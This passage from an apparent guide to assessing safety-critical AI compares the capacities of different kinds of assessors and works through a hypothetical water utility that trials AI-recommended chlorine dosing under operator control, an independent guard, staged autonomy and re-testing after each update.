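The table gives a rough judgement of what each kind of assessor can usually provide. "Strong" means a well-chosen group normally has the capacity, though individual groups vary widely.

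| Capacity | Volunteer group | Academic group | Developer or operator | Government body | Professional assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the sector | Strong if members work in it | Strong in teaching hospitals, patchy elsewhere | Operator strong | Sector regulators strong | Often limited |
| Safety engineering | Strong for guidance | Strong in specialist groups | Strong in some industries | Sector regulators strong | Varies |
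| AI testing | Broad but shallow | Strong | Developer strong | Strong in testing institutes | Strong |
| Security | Strong for basics | Strong in specialist groups | Varies | Strong in security agencies | Strong in specialist firms |
| Study of how people use the system | Useful for observation | Strong | Operator has access but may lack the methods | Varies | Varies |
| Statistics | Varies | Strong | Often weak in small operators | Strong | Strong |
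| Secure handling of evidence | Usually weak | Varies | Varies | Usually strong | Usually strong |
| Monitoring after deployment | Weak | Weak once a grant ends | Strong if staff have time | Mostly through reports | Strong with a long contract |
| Authority to demand a response | None | None | Can repair or switch off the system | Strong in regulators, weak in testing institutes | Only through a contract or law |

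Professional assessors of AI may need help with sector knowledge and safety engineering. They could get it from established safety companies such as Intertek, which mainly assess other kinds of equipment.

No column in the table is strong in every row. Even a regulator that can order a plant to stop dosing usually depends on the operator for daily records and on the developer to explain the model.

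### Dividing the work at a water plant

A hypothetical water utility serving 8,000 people wants AI to set its chlorine dose. It has six operators and no AI specialists. The staffing figures here are illustrative.

| Who | Main tasks | Person-days in the first year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | List hazards, run the trial, keep logs, practise manual control | 60 |
| Developer | Write the safety case, explain the data and updates, repair faults | 40 |
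| Professional assessor | Test the model, guard and security; challenge the safety case | 45 |
| University team | Design and analyse the trial, observe the operators | 30 |
| Volunteers | Help with basic security, write a counter-case | 12 |
| State drinking-water regulator | Approve dose limits, read the findings, order changes | 8 |

The total is 195 person-days. The four volunteers provide about 6 percent of that, at three days each. Two help the utility change passwords and disconnect equipment from the internet. The other two have not advised the utility, so they are free to write the counter-case.

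For the first year, the AI recommends a dose every hour, but an operator makes the decision. The university team compares the recommendations with the operators' doses and later measurements of the water. Because conditions change slowly, the team counts only one independent trial per day. If there are no dangerous recommendations in 365 trials, the team can rule out a failure rate above about one in 120. That is not nearly enough evidence to let the AI work without protection.

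If 20 utilities used the same version of the model and pooled their results, they would have 7,300 trials and could rule out an average failure rate above about one in 2,400. Even if the average were low, the model could still do badly at a plant with unusual water.

Pooling also saves work. Sammarco and Fries allow assessors to reuse results for a common product if they also assess the effect of any changes. Suppose 90 of the 195 days are for the product and 105 are for the site. If twenty utilities shared the product work, each would need about 110 days, including 4.5 days for its share of that work. Each would still have to do its own site work, because each plant has its own sensors, staff and river.

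The professional assessor feeds thousands of safe and unsafe doses to the guard, which has its own chlorine sensor, and checks that it blocks the unsafe ones and allows the safe ones. The assessor also reviews the counter-case, makes sure the developer has answered each objection, and sends the findings directly to the utility and the regulator.

If the regulator approves, a named manager at the utility decides whether to let the AI control the pump. At first the AI can change the dose only slightly, and the range widens in stages. Operators check the system every day and run the plant by hand once a month. The assessor returns every six months and whenever the developer proposes an update.

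After each update, the AI goes back to only recommending doses until the assessor has replayed the recorded cases with the new version and checked its performance on live data. If the developer updates the model too often for these checks, or won't give notice of changes, the utility should use the AI only for recommendations.
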